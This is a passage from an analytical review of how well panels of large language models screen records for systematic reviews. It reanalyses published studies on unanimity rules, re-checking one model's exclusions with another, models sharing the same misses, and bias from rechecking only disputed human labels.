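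The wording of the criteria may account for some of the shared misses, because all three models receive the same wording. Menon's reviewers required that a document be available in HTML format, which an abstract doesn't reveal, and Li, Sun and Tan gave every model that condition. One question in the measles prompts was whether measles was the study's "main focus". Hu and colleagues noticed that this phrase caused confusion over inclusion, and they could not resolve it by revising the prompt. Neither paper traces individual misses to these phrases, so this is a guess. The panels also differed in make-up. The authors recommend models from different families, but two of the three models in the Li, Sun and Tan datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from OpenAI.

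### A comparison that drops the disputed records

Hilkenmeier and colleagues conclude that unanimity performs better than majority voting on every key measure, supporting this with one-tailed tests across the six datasets. But they score majority voting on all records and unanimity only on those where all three models agree. The two methods make identical decisions on those records, so the whole difference comes from leaving the disputed records out of unanimity's score. This difference would appear whenever majority voting does worse on disputed records than on agreed ones.

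That result still confirms that the majority is more often wrong on records where the models disagree. It doesn't show that a review using the unanimity rule makes better decisions overall, because that also depends on the people who read the disputed records. A fair comparison applies the complete procedures to the same records, as in the second table, but even that comparison favours unanimity because it assumes those people make no mistakes. The trial by Gartlehner and colleagues found that a single screener misses about 13% of relevant papers, and disputed records are unlikely to be easier to screen than an ordinary list.

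The significance tests add little. The sixth dataset contains the fifth, so the six results come from five reviews. Sensitivity was tied in one review and improved in the other four, which gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.0625 on a sign test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The authors present the choice as a trade-off in which a team automates fewer decisions but gets better ones. They also describe the study as a proof of concept whose results may not carry over to other reviews. Within those limits, the result is useful. A team that had planned to accept every majority vote would do better to have people read the disputed records, if it has enough staff time. Disputed records made up between 15% and 43% of the list in these datasets.

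### Tuning and scoring on the same records

The authors revised their prompt 22 times to match the consensus decisions on 471 records, then measured the models' performance on the same records. The prompt may therefore fit peculiarities of that sample. The second dataset from their review doesn't fully remove the problem, because its 2,049 agreed records include the 402 from the calibration sample.

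Subtracting one set from the other leaves 1,647 agreed records that played no part in the tuning.

| Agreed records | Relevant, kept | Relevant, excluded | Irrelevant, kept | Irrelevant, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration sample (402) | 49 | 1 | 4 | 348 |
| Other records (1,647) | 186 | 1 | 40 | 1,420 |

On the untuned records, the error rate doubled from 1.2% to 2.5%, and precision fell from 92% to 82%. Sensitivity stayed high, with one miss among 187 relevant records. F1 was 0.901, just above the 0.9 that the stopping rule requires. If the tuning made the models look better than they were, it mainly understated wrong inclusions, which a team can correct later by reading more papers.

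The reference standard is also weaker for these 1,647 records. Three people had agreed on every decision in the calibration sample, but only the research assistant judged the rest. Some of the 40 apparent wrong inclusions may be relevant papers that the assistant overlooked, in which case the models did better than the table shows. It is more worrying that the assistant and the models may have excluded some of the same relevant papers, because these would count as correct exclusions. There would be few such papers if the assistant's misses were independent of the models'. Even an assistant who overlooked 13% of relevant papers would have caught most of those that the models all missed, and the assistant caught only one. But the misses may not be independent, because an abstract that leaves out the decisive fact can mislead both a person and a model.

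Hilkenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not replace a consensus standard. They also advise against making it routine, because reading all the agreed records uses up much of the labour the method saves. Checking a smaller random sample would take less work.

### What the stopping rule measures

Models can agree and still be wrong, so the team compares their unanimous decisions with human ones in a calibration sample before relying on them. The paper's main defence of this method is the Meijboom dataset. Among the agreed records in that dataset, alpha was 0.62 and F1 was 0.78, both below the limits, so a team following the procedure would have stopped and screened the list by hand.

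Meijboom is an awkward example, though, because it is the only one of the six datasets in which the models missed no relevant papers. It failed the rule because they kept 14 irrelevant records out of 75. Menon and Measles would both have passed, although they would have lost the largest share of relevant papers. Menon had an alpha of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.92, but the models had excluded 15% of the relevant papers on which they agreed. Measles had an alpha of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.91, but the models had agreed on excluding about 60 relevant papers.

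This happens because alpha and F1 give a wrong exclusion the same weight as a wrong inclusion. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) recommend that evaluations prioritise lost evidence, the relevant papers a model wrongly excludes, and rank models partly by a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that weights errors by how serious their consequences are. Teams could do this under Hilkenmeier and colleagues' approach, which allows other measures and limits. With a minimum sensitivity of 95% among the agreed records, Menon and measles would both have failed and Meijboom would have passed.

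A calibration sample may be too small to support such a limit. The study's sample had 50 relevant records among the agreed ones, and one miss in 50 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 89% to nearly 100%. The topic was also favourable, since roughly one record in seven was relevant. The Cochrane search on stroke units returned 20,319 records, of which 7 were relevant. A 20% calibration sample from that search would require each reviewer to make about 4,000 decisions and would probably contain one or two relevant papers. Alpha and F1 would then depend almost entirely on how the models classified those papers.

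### Whether newer models change the result

All the models in the paper's own review date from 2023 or early 2024, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are weaker still. Newer models might make fewer errors and so share fewer of them. Fagerberg and colleagues, who got high sensitivity from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a heart-disease review, suggest that combining models could offset the errors peculiar to each, but disagreement already exposes those errors. For unanimous decisions to become more reliable, the errors that models share would also have to become rarer.

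Newer models have not improved uniformly at screening. Across the software-engineering reviews in Huotala and colleagues' sample, the average Matthews correlation coefficient rose only from 0.347 for seven older models to 0.365 for eight newer ones.

The gaze review allows a direct test with two newer models, although Figalová and colleagues did not set it up as one. With records in files of about 100, GPT-5.4 missed 55 of the 316 eligible papers and Gemini 3 missed 72. Both models missed the same 21 papers, whereas independent errors would have produced about 12 or 13 shared misses. Under the unanimity rule, people would have read the 433 records on which the models differed, or 38% of the list, and could have reached a sensitivity of at most 93%. A third model might have marked some of the 21 for inclusion, which would have sent them to human review, but it would also have given people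 more records to read. As with the human pair in that study, the true number of shared misses may be higher because the full-text checks were incomplete.

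## Re-checking one model's exclusions with another

A team that screens with one model can ask a second model to re-read whatever the first excluded. Witkowski, Martin and colleagues tried this on five real reviews at Crystallise, the British consultancy that employs them. They presented the results as *MULTI-AI MODEL TRIAGE IN LITERATURE REVIEWS CONCENTRATES HUMAN REVIEW* at the November 2026 European conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics.

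The five reviews contained 26,778 records, and human decisions served as the reference standard. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, screened first, and a small model running locally then re-screened the records it had excluded. In some reviews the second model recovered 60% to 75% of the relevant studies that GPT-5-nano had missed. Sensitivity rose from 96.3% to 98.9% in a review of treatments for chronic liver disease, and from 94.1% to 97.3% in a review of genomic tests for cancer. In other reviews the second model repeated most of GPT-5-nano's wrong exclusions and recovered only 5% to 26% of the missed studies.

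A team can't assume that a second model will recover many of the papers the first one missed. If the first model finds 94% of the relevant papers, recovering 75% of its misses raises sensitivity to 98.5%, while recovering 5% raises it only to 94.3%. Clear criteria don't explain why the second check helps more in some reviews than in others. Witkowski and colleagues describe the liver review as well specified and the cancer review as broad in scope, yet the second check helped in both.

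These results come from a conference abstract about the company's own workflow. The abstract gives sensitivity before and after the check for only two reviews, both successes. The cancer figures imply that the second model recovered about 54% of the missed studies, below the stated range of 60% to 75%.

### When all three models exclude a record

Crystallise also tested a full panel of GPT-5-nano and two small open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Under the unanimity rule, this workflow settled between 48% and 79% of records without human review. In the two well-specified reviews, it kept at least 99% of the relevant studies.

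The panel did worse in a review of rare infections. The three models unanimously excluded 32% of the records, and 6% of those exclusions were wrong, so about 1.9% of all the records were relevant studies that every model missed. Inclusion rates across the five reviews ranged from 12% to 57%, so the workflow lost between 3% and 16% of the infections review's relevant studies before anyone saw them, depending on that review's inclusion rate.

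The accuracy of a panel's exclusions is a poor guide to its sensitivity unless the reader also knows how common relevant records are. In the cancer review, 38% of the unanimous exclusions were wrong, but the loss may have been small because relevant records were very common and the models excluded few records together. High accuracy is more likely to mislead. Suppose a panel screens 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and excludes half of the relevant ones and 95% of the rest. Nearly 99% of its exclusions are correct, but it has lost 100 relevant papers.

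### Keeping a record if any model keeps it

If the second model doesn't see the first one's answers, re-checking exclusions gives the same result as having both models screen the whole list and dropping only the records both exclude. Researchers often call the latter method an "OR" rule or a parallel ensemble. A person reads each disputed abstract under the unanimity rule, but the any-model-keeps rule skips this step and sends disputed records straight to full-text assessment.

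At the start, both rules lose the relevant papers that every model excludes. An experiment with the any-model-keeps rule therefore also measures the highest sensitivity that a human queue could reach with the same models.

Keeping a record if either agent keeps it lowers precision, because the rule retains both agents' wrong inclusions. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, with an error correlation of 0.4, one agent alone finds 90% of the relevant papers and keeps 980 irrelevant ones. Adding a second agent under this rule raises sensitivity to 95.4% and wrong inclusions to 1,509. Some teams instead keep a record only if both agents keep it, which cuts wrong inclusions to 451 but lowers sensitivity to about 85%.

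### Sixty-six perfect combinations

The most cited evidence for combining models comes from Sanghera and colleagues. They gave six models six prompts on their balanced set of 800 records. Five prompts ranged from neutral to strongly biased towards inclusion, and the sixth showed only the title. They paired the models with one another and with the three human screeners, and the screeners with each other. They tested two rules, one that kept a record if either member of the pair kept it and one that required both to keep it. Sixty-six pairs found every relevant record, with a precision of up to 45.8%.

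The paper doesn't state how many pairs were tried, but we can count the possible pairs from the design. Pairing every prompt of each model with every prompt of the other five gives 540 combinations. Pairs of a model and a person add 108, and pairs of people add 3. Applying two rules to each pair makes about 1,300 attempts. With so many attempts, it is reasonable to suspect that some pairs got perfect results by luck.

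Luck played only a small part, though, because GPT-3.5 with the prompt labelled "heavy" found every relevant record on its own. Under the any-model-keeps rule, any pair that includes a screener with perfect sensitivity also has perfect sensitivity. If two GPT-3.5 prompts were perfect alone, each would form 30 perfect pairs with the other models' prompts and 3 with the researchers. That makes 66 pairs, 60 of two models and 6 of a model and a person, which matches the published numbers. The best precision, 45.8%, is also the precision of GPT-3.5 alone.

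These 66 results are therefore not evidence that different models correct one another's errors. GPT-3.5 missed nothing because it excluded little, keeping 61% of the irrelevant records in the set of 800.

The larger test, on 119,695 records, could not correct this because it added only irrelevant records. All 271 relevant records from the 23 reviews were already in the set of 800, so the larger test gave new evidence about precision but only repeated the earlier test of sensitivity. Sanghera and colleagues also chose the "heavy" prompt for the larger test because it had already found all 271. Even if the prompt had been chosen in advance, no misses in 271 records would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%.

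Sanghera and colleagues write in their abstract that the best precision fell from 45.8% to 14.5% on the full set. The 14.5% comes from a different kind of pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the both-must-keep rule, which found only 69% of the relevant papers. The four pairs that still had perfect sensitivity all included GPT-3.5, and their precision was between 0.36% and 0.39%. A team using the best of these four would have to assess almost 70,000 papers in full text to find 271 relevant ones.

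### Misses that strong models shared

The pairs without GPT-3.5 are more informative. Sanghera and colleagues report the sensitivity of each model and each pair on the full set, so subtraction gives the number of misses each pair shares.

| Pair | Missed by each, of 271 | Missed by both | Expected if errors were independent | Irrelevant records kept by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 26 and 43 | 13 | 4.1 | 28,400 |
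| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 48 | 17 | 4.6 | 6,500 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 and 66 | 18 | 6.3 | 7,100 |
| Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 and 48 | 23 | 7.6 | 27,100 |
| Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 and 66 | 23 | 10.5 | 27,400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 and 66 | 30 | 11.7 | 3,800 |

Every pair of models shared two to four times as many misses as would be expected if their errors were independent, even though the models in each pair came from different companies. The error correlations were about 0.3 to 0.4. Pooling the reviews probably raises these correlations somewhat, because a review that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

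A second model still helped. GPT-4o missed 26 relevant papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 9 of them but added about 400 irrelevant records, while Llama 3 recovered 13 but added some 22,000. Most teams would accept the extra screening with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Llama 3.

If people had instead checked the records on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, they would have read about 4,900, or 4% of the list. These included 40 relevant papers. Even if people had recognised all 40, the final sensitivity would have been 93.7%, well short of Cochrane's 99%.

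The table also shows why a recovery rate like Crystallise's should be interpreted with care, since it depends on which model goes first. Gemini recovered 8 of GPT-4o's 26 misses, or 31%. In the reverse order, GPT-4o recovered 48 of Gemini's 66 misses, or 73%. Both models missed the same 18 papers in either order. A high recovery rate can simply mean that the first model was weak and left many papers to recover. Teams should ask what share of all relevant papers both models missed, because the order doesn't affect that figure.

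### A test with the rule fixed in advance

*Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* avoids the problem of choosing the best pair afterwards, because it settled on GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the test. The rule, also set beforehand, was to keep a record if either model kept it. The test used 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews published in May and June 2025, and the reviewers had included 330 of those records.

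The pair missed 1 of the 330 included papers (it found 99.7%) when run through the ordinary chat websites, and 3 when run through the programming interface. Gemini alone missed between 6 and 18, depending on the run. The models' misses overlapped very little in this study, which is the strongest result in favour of a second check.

Specificity was again low, at 49.3%, so about half of the papers that the Cochrane reviewers had excluded would have gone on to full-text assessment. This figure understates how well the models would do on an ordinary list, where most irrelevant records are easier to exclude. Here the reviewers had decided from the full text, while the models saw only titles and abstracts. The models' tendency to keep papers may also account for part of the high sensitivity, since two models that keep half of the irrelevant papers are less likely to both exclude the same relevant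 one.

Combining weaker models helped less. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) paired lightweight models on two psychiatric reviews. They tested the rule that keeps an abstract if either model would keep it, along with two stricter rules, and found modest gains in sensitivity. On the larger review, which had 7,741 abstracts and 71 included papers, most single models had done poorly, and the pairs' sensitivity was still poor. The second model in each pair saw the first one's decision and stated confidence, which may have made it less likely to disagree.

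### Two models with the same sensitivity

*Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) compared four models on five clinical questions from Japan's 2024 guidelines on sepsis. The searches had returned 16,669 records, of which the guideline's reviewers finally included 41. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a pooled sensitivity of 0.94. If each missed 6% of the relevant papers, re-checking one model's exclusions with the other could recover only the papers that the second model had not also missed.

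Both models in fact found all 41 relevant papers, as the counts for each question confirm. The 0.94 comes from a statistical correction. Analysts usually add half a record to each count when they pool proportions of exactly 100%. Doing this for the five questions, which had 8, 4, 4, 17 and 8 relevant papers, and averaging the results in the standard way gives 0.94, with the same confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.98 that Oami and colleagues report. Because neither model missed a paper, we can't tell from their identical figures whether they tend to make the same errors.

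Of the other two models, GPT-4o missed four papers and Llama 3.3 missed two. Both of Llama's misses were on the first question, where GPT-4o also missed two. The models may have missed the same two papers, but the published counts aren't enough to tell.

Oami and colleagues also scored the models against the larger set of 252 records that people had kept after reading titles and abstracts. On this set, pooled sensitivity was 0.93 for Gemini and 0.95 for Claude. After seeing these results, they tried the any-model-keeps rule. On the fourth question, Gemini and Claude together found 99% of the 70 relevant records, so both missed the same one. Specificity was 70%, so the pair wrongly kept almost 1,300 irrelevant records. On the first question, Claude and GPT-4o together found 94% of the 112 relevant records, so both missed the same seven or so.

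This larger set is a less reliable standard than the final 41. Of the 18 people who made the original decisions, 83% had never published a systematic review, and some of the records they kept turned out to be ineligible on full text. Excluding one of those records counts as an error only when the model is judged against the first screening. The 41 papers are a better guide to what a review would lose, but they are too few to measure a low miss rate precisely. Finding all 41 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 91%.

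### Published reviews that relied on agreement

Several reviews from 2026 have used two models for the actual screening. Few of their authors checked the records that both models excluded.

*Patient-Specific Implant Design* (Barbilian, Moga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for designing bone implants to fit individual patients. Simple text rules first removed 2,682 of 5,059 records. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the remaining 2,377 without seeing each other's answers, and the team removed a record only if both models excluded it. This left 924 records. No person checked a sample of the 1,453 that both models excluded.

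Barbilian and colleagues acknowledge that "no human-verified subsample exists" for the review. Re-screening a random sample of 25 records that the text rules had removed turned up no mistakes, but they calculated that, with so small a sample, up to 13.7% of the removals, or 353 papers, could still be wrong. They made no such estimate for the records that both models excluded, although an error shared by the models would also wrongly exclude papers.

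Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, screened 1,888 records with two models from Meta, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. People made the decisions on records where the models disagreed or where either model rated its own confidence below 80%. To validate the method, the team labelled 150 records by hand and found 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 missed 26 of these and Llama 4 Scout missed 16.

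Wang and colleagues argue that comparing the two models and having people resolve the conflicts makes the process more reliable. Measuring the improvement requires the number of relevant records that both models missed. The team had the decisions needed to count these shared misses but reports only each model's total. There could be anywhere from 0 to 16, so the best possible sensitivity of the procedure, ignoring the confidence check, could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. There would be about 5 shared misses if the models' errors were independent, and about 11 if the errors had a correlation of 0.4.

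Wang and colleagues describe the validation sample as random, but 53% of its records were relevant, whereas the screening kept only 21% of the full list. Either the sample was not a simple random draw or the screening excluded many relevant papers.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a review of software for analysing teaching evaluations, provides rare direct evidence on wrong exclusions shared between models. The evidence comes from the full-text stage, where Qwen and DeepSeek models judged whole papers. One author judged 60 of the same papers and reached a clear decision to include or exclude 53 of them. The review's hand-labelled abstracts could not reveal wrong exclusions because they came only from records already marked for inclusion.

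Qwen and DeepSeek agreed on 51 of the 53 papers, with a kappa of 0.92. Of the 38 papers that the author considered eligible, Qwen excluded 4, and DeepSeek excluded the same 4 and one more. Reviewing only the papers on which the models disagreed would have caught DeepSeek's additional exclusion but none of the 4 that both models excluded.

The missed papers found in the check were restored to the review, but the check covered only a small part of the 957 papers the models judged. If the models excluded eligible papers at the same rate among the rest, the review is missing nearly 50 studies, compared with the 421 it includes. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers were a convenience sample labelled by one person, and 4 out of 38 is compatible with a rate from 3% to 25%.

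Re-screening excluded records can help most when the second screen uses better information. Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, reviewed the use of AI to measure plaque in coronary arteries. An AI agent first picked 135 of 1,415 records from titles alone, truncated to 118 characters. Another agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, later re-screened the 1,280 rejected records with full titles and abstracts. This led the team to 110 eligible records beyond the 121 it already had, so the first screen had missed almost half of the combined total. Much of the gain must have come from the abstracts, so the change of agent can't explain all of it.

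### Requiring models to agree

Some teams now use models only if they agree often enough. In the protocol for *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, a planned review of psychotherapy trials, two people first independently screen a calibration sample of 10% of the records. The team will use DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the remaining records only if each model matches the human decisions on at least 90% of the sample and the models match each other on at least 95%. The team will treat decisions the models agree on as provisional and flag disagreements for people to review.

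The second condition can lead the team to choose the wrong pair of agents. Two agents that each err on 10% of records reach 95% agreement only if their errors correlate at about 0.72 or more, so the team would reject an equally accurate pair with independent errors.

If fewer than one record in ten is relevant, two models that excluded every record would also meet both conditions. The team plans to calculate each model's sensitivity on the calibration sample, and setting a minimum sensitivity would rule out such a pair. Two models that met this minimum could still exclude some of the same relevant records. A limit on the share of relevant records that both models exclude would address this directly, and the team could calculate that share from decisions it will already have collected.

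## When models agree with one another and differ from human reviewers

So far, any decision that differed from the human label has counted as a model's mistake. But when several models give the same answer and the human label is different, the models may share an error or the label may be wrong. Treating every human label as correct counts both cases as false agreement, and may therefore exaggerate how often models err together.

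### Eight small models and 1,020 trial abstracts

In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) had a person recheck labels that several models contradicted. They used 1,020 abstracts of randomised trials in rheumatology and eight open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each, small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models had to decide whether each trial tested a drug and extract the number of patients randomised. Neither task is screening, but the drug question resembles a single inclusion criterion. To create the human standard, two people did both tasks independently and a third settled their disagreements.

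Every model received the same prompt, which defined the terms and gave five examples. Courvoisier and colleagues tried every possible panel of three to seven models and counted an answer only if enough models on the panel gave it, with thresholds from about half the panel to all of it. The table shows medians across panels.

| Task | Models that must agree | Abstracts with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right |
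|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or not | 2 of 3 | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| Drug or not | 3 of 4 | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| Drug or not | 4 of 5 | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| Drug or not | 3 of 3 | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Number of patients | 3 of 4 | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| Number of patients | 4 of 5 | 89.9% | 99.2% |

On the drug task, the majority in panels of three models was wrong on about 72 abstracts. All three models agreed on about 776 abstracts and were wrong on 14 of those, so the other 58 errors were among the 240 or so that split the panel. People who read only the split abstracts, 24% of the total, would have seen roughly 80% of the majority's errors. The calibration sample in the study by Hilkenmeier and colleagues gave a similar figure, 77%.

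Weak models mostly added work by leaving more abstracts without an accepted answer. When all five models on a panel had to agree, the share of abstracts with an accepted answer fell from 70% for the most accurate panels to almost 40% for the least accurate. The accuracy of accepted answers hardly depended on which models were on the panel, because weak models rarely reached the agreement threshold together.

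Fourteen unanimous errors are few, but many more than independent models would make. Courvoisier and colleagues report individual accuracies ranging from 64% to 93% on the drug task. At those accuracies, an average panel of three models with independent errors would be unanimously wrong on about two abstracts.

Courvoisier and colleagues argue that their method filters out errors because models trained on different data give different wrong answers. That can be true of the number task, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all agree. The results fit this distinction. The average model was about as accurate on the yes/no drug task (87%) as on the number task (89%), but panels that required four of five models to agree accepted about 19 wrong answers on the drug task and 7 on the number task.

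### Whether the panels beat people

A single reviewer was right on 89.4% of abstracts in the drug task and 94.6% in the number task. The human standard, which added a second reviewer and an adjudicator, was right on 96.3% and 98.3%. The University of Geneva's press release, *Is AI better than humans to perform Meta-analyses?*, reported that AI was over 97% accurate, "surpassing human accuracy".

Like Hilkenmeier and colleagues' comparison of unanimity with majority voting, this one leaves the disputed cases out of the panels' score but keeps them in the human score. A fair comparison would add the human decisions on those cases to the panels' score.

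With a threshold of four out of five on the drug task, people would decide about 137 abstracts, and the accepted answers would contain about 19 errors. The human standard contained 38 errors, so the combined procedure would do better if people got fewer than 19 of the 137 wrong, or 14%. A single reviewer errs on 10.6% of all the abstracts and probably on more of the hard ones, so the team might need two people for these abstracts. The procedure may well beat the human standard, but the published accuracy figures don't establish that.

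### Who was right in the contested cases

On the drug task, at least four of the eight models contradicted the human standard on 88 abstracts. A fourth reviewer rechecked these and sided with the models in 38 cases (43%) and with the human standard in 50. On the number task there were 45 such cases, and the reviewer sided with the models in 18 (40%). Adopting the models' answer in all of these cases would therefore have introduced more errors than it corrected.

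Four models out of eight is a lenient threshold for agreement, since on a yes/no question it can mean an even split. Courvoisier and colleagues report a single result for all 88 cases, so the models may have been right more often when seven or eight of them agreed.

In the vast majority of these cases, the two original reviewers had disagreed with each other and the third had decided, so the models' answers mostly differed from the human decision on abstracts that people had already found difficult. The two reviewers disagreed on many more abstracts than these. If 89.4% is their average accuracy, they must have disagreed on at least 140.

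The corrections on the drug task also went almost entirely one way, with 37 of the 38 changed labels going from drug to non-drug. Careless errors would have gone in both directions, so the original reviewers probably used a different definition of "drug" from the one in the prompt. *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which tested a model that extracts facts about research practice, describes a similar problem. About a third of its audited "data sharing" labels needed correcting, more because of disagreement over the definition than oversight. Some disagreements don't involve an error. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Dealing with imperfections in validation data* points out that two readings of the same text can both be justifiable. Such a record has no correct label until the team settles its definition.

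Human error is clearer in number extraction, where some abstracts give only the size of each treatment group and the reader has to add the numbers up. Single reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on these abstracts than on the others, while the models were only 3 to 6 points less accurate. Even after adjudication, the human standard was right on 97% of these abstracts, compared with 99.9% of the others. When several models agree with one another against a human label, they therefore deserve more trust if the question is a sum than if it is what counts as a drug.

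The fourth reviewer could read the models' justifications while deciding. A fluent explanation for one side may sway a person on a borderline case, so the figures of 38 and 18 may be too high. In a fairer recheck, the reviewer would see both answers without knowing which came from the models.

### Errors that rechecking cannot find

Courvoisier and colleagues used the corrected labels as their reference for all later results. But the reviewer rechecked only the abstracts on which at least four models contradicted the human standard. If people and most of the models made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed and both were scored as correct.

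An invented example shows how large this effect can be. People label 1,000 abstracts and get 50 wrong. A panel of models also gets 50 wrong, so its true accuracy is 95%. An infallible reviewer then rechecks every abstract on which the panel and the people disagree.

| Errors that people and models share | Models' accuracy against the original labels | Models' accuracy after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
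| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 94% | 97% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Rechecking the records on which models and human reviewers disagree gives a correct measure of their accuracy only when they share no errors. As they share more errors, both appear more accurate than they are, and if they share all their errors, there are no disagreements to recheck.

*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports a similar result from a simulation with a fallible reviewer. Two simulated people labelled each of 100 documents, and a third settled their disagreements. Each person was right 80% of the time on average. A simulated model that was slightly worse than a person had a true sensitivity of 0.77, but its sensitivity measured against the human labels was 0.63. After a fourth simulated person relabelled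 only the documents on which the model and the human labels differed, the measured sensitivity rose to 0.80, an overestimate. This was a single random draw on a small set, but the bias it illustrates follows from the arithmetic. The simulated errors were also independent, so shared mistakes arose only by chance. If people and models tend to make mistakes on the same abstracts, the overestimate will be larger.

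Researchers who evaluate medical tests have known about this problem for decades. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe "discrepant resolution" as the traditional remedy for an imperfect standard. A laboratory compares a new test with the imperfect one and applies a further test only where the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of such methods, advises against discrepant resolution because it produces biased estimates. An appendix to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also describes problems with the practice.

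For the drug task, 96.3% is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy of the human standard, provided the fourth reviewer's corrections were right, because nobody rechecked the other 932 labels. If 1% of those were wrong, the human standard would be 95.4% accurate. The panels' accuracy would also fall, because the models mostly agreed with those labels. With a threshold of four out of five, it could drop from 97.8% to about 96.8%.

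### Software-engineering reviews

In the software-engineering reviews that Huotala and colleagues studied, models agree with one another much more than with people. The team's benchmark, *SESR-Eval* (2025), draws on the 24 published reviews, out of 169 examined, whose research data were suitable. Its labels are the original reviewers' screening decisions. In the October 2026 follow-up, the mean AC1 between nine models was 0.830 on the 5% sample, while the mean Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between eight newer models and the human decisions was only 0.365.

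*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* also found that three recent models agreed well with one another on the quality of research abstracts but only moderately with human experts.

Comparing 0.830 with 0.365 exaggerates the gap, however, because the two numbers come from different measures and partly different models. Only two of the eight newer models were among the nine whose agreement Huotala and colleagues measured. The average MCC also includes two reviews with no excluded records, where the coefficient is undefined and counts as zero. Without them, 0.365 would be about 0.40.

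The published results for the nine models on the full benchmark allow agreement between models and agreement with human reviewers to be compared on a single scale. Each model's precision and sensitivity determine how many records it keeps. The MCC between two models can be calculated from those counts and their AC1, and a similar calculation gives each model's AC1 with the human decisions.

| Measure on the full benchmark | Between two models | Between a model and the human decisions |
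|---|---|---|
| Mean AC1 | 0.86 | about 0.83 |
| MCC, lowest to highest | about 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.39 to 0.46 |

Measured by AC1, models agree with the human reviewers almost as much as they agree with one another. Only 12% of the records are relevant, so the records that both sides exclude dominate the measure in both comparisons. The gap is wider on the 5% sample, where 21% are relevant: agreement is 0.83 between models and about 0.74 between a model and the human reviewers. By MCC, which gives joint exclusions less weight, even the two least similar models agree more with each other than the best model does with the human reviewers. The rarity of relevant papers therefore distorts the size of the gap but isn't the reason it exists.

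The same figures show that the models tend to disagree with the human decisions on the same records. If two models disagreed with the human decisions independently, the MCC between the models would be the product of their MCCs with the human decisions. For the two best models, that product is 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21, but every pair of models has an MCC of at least 0.5. Combining 24 reviews of varying difficulty explains some of the excess, but probably not all of it. When two models disagree with the human decision on the same record, they share an error only if the human label is right.

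### Faulty labels or shared errors

Huotala and colleagues expect that some labels are wrong. They also suspect that some reviewers used more than the title and abstract, in which case a model could misjudge a record because it lacked that information. But they consider it highly unlikely that these problems alone explain the weak results.

A rough calculation suggests that faulty human labels explain only some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's misses. The model missed 2,214 of the 4,197 papers that human reviewers had included. If 43% of those missed papers had been included wrongly, the model would still have missed 1,262 of the remaining 3,245 relevant papers, or 39%. The 43% is a generous allowance for faulty labels, because it is the rate at which the fourth reviewer sided with the models in a lenient recheck of another task, the drug task.

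The three researchers who re-screened records for Sanghera and colleagues also departed from published labels. A screener with their average sensitivity and specificity would have an MCC of about 0.70 on a list with 12% relevant records, compared with 0.39 to 0.46 for the models. This gap is large, although medical criteria may be easier to apply than those in software engineering.

Shared model error therefore probably explains most of the gap, and faulty labels and missing information explain some of it. In seven difficult reviews, the sample contained 107 relevant papers. GPT-5.5 missed 95 of them, Claude Opus 4.7 missed 99 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 92, so all three must have missed at least 72 of the same papers. Because each model missed about nine papers in ten, they would have shared about 76 misses even if their errors were independent, so these figures don't show that the models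 are unusually alike. Most of the new models ran at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might improve the results.

In clinical reviews, by contrast, models can have almost no missed papers in common. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reported the decisions of a Gemini, a Llama and a Qwen model on five medical reviews with 10,819 records, of which 181 were relevant. Qwen missed 33 of the relevant records, Llama 5 and Gemini 2. The counts for each review imply that all three models missed at most one paper in common. This is largely because Gemini missed so few, though it also wrongly kept 645 records. People checking the disagreements would have found nearly all the papers that Qwen missed.

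### Agreement on single criteria

Huotala and colleagues also had the nine models judge each criterion separately. Mean AC1 was 0.778 for the 93 inclusion criteria and 0.868 for the 110 exclusion criteria. Agreement was nearly perfect on simple facts such as whether a paper was in English. AC1 was only 0.065 on a criterion from a review of minimum viable products (early versions of software that a company releases to test an idea). That criterion required that papers "do not mainly comprise" work on software products, but its examples, hardware and connected devices, show that the reviewers meant the opposite.

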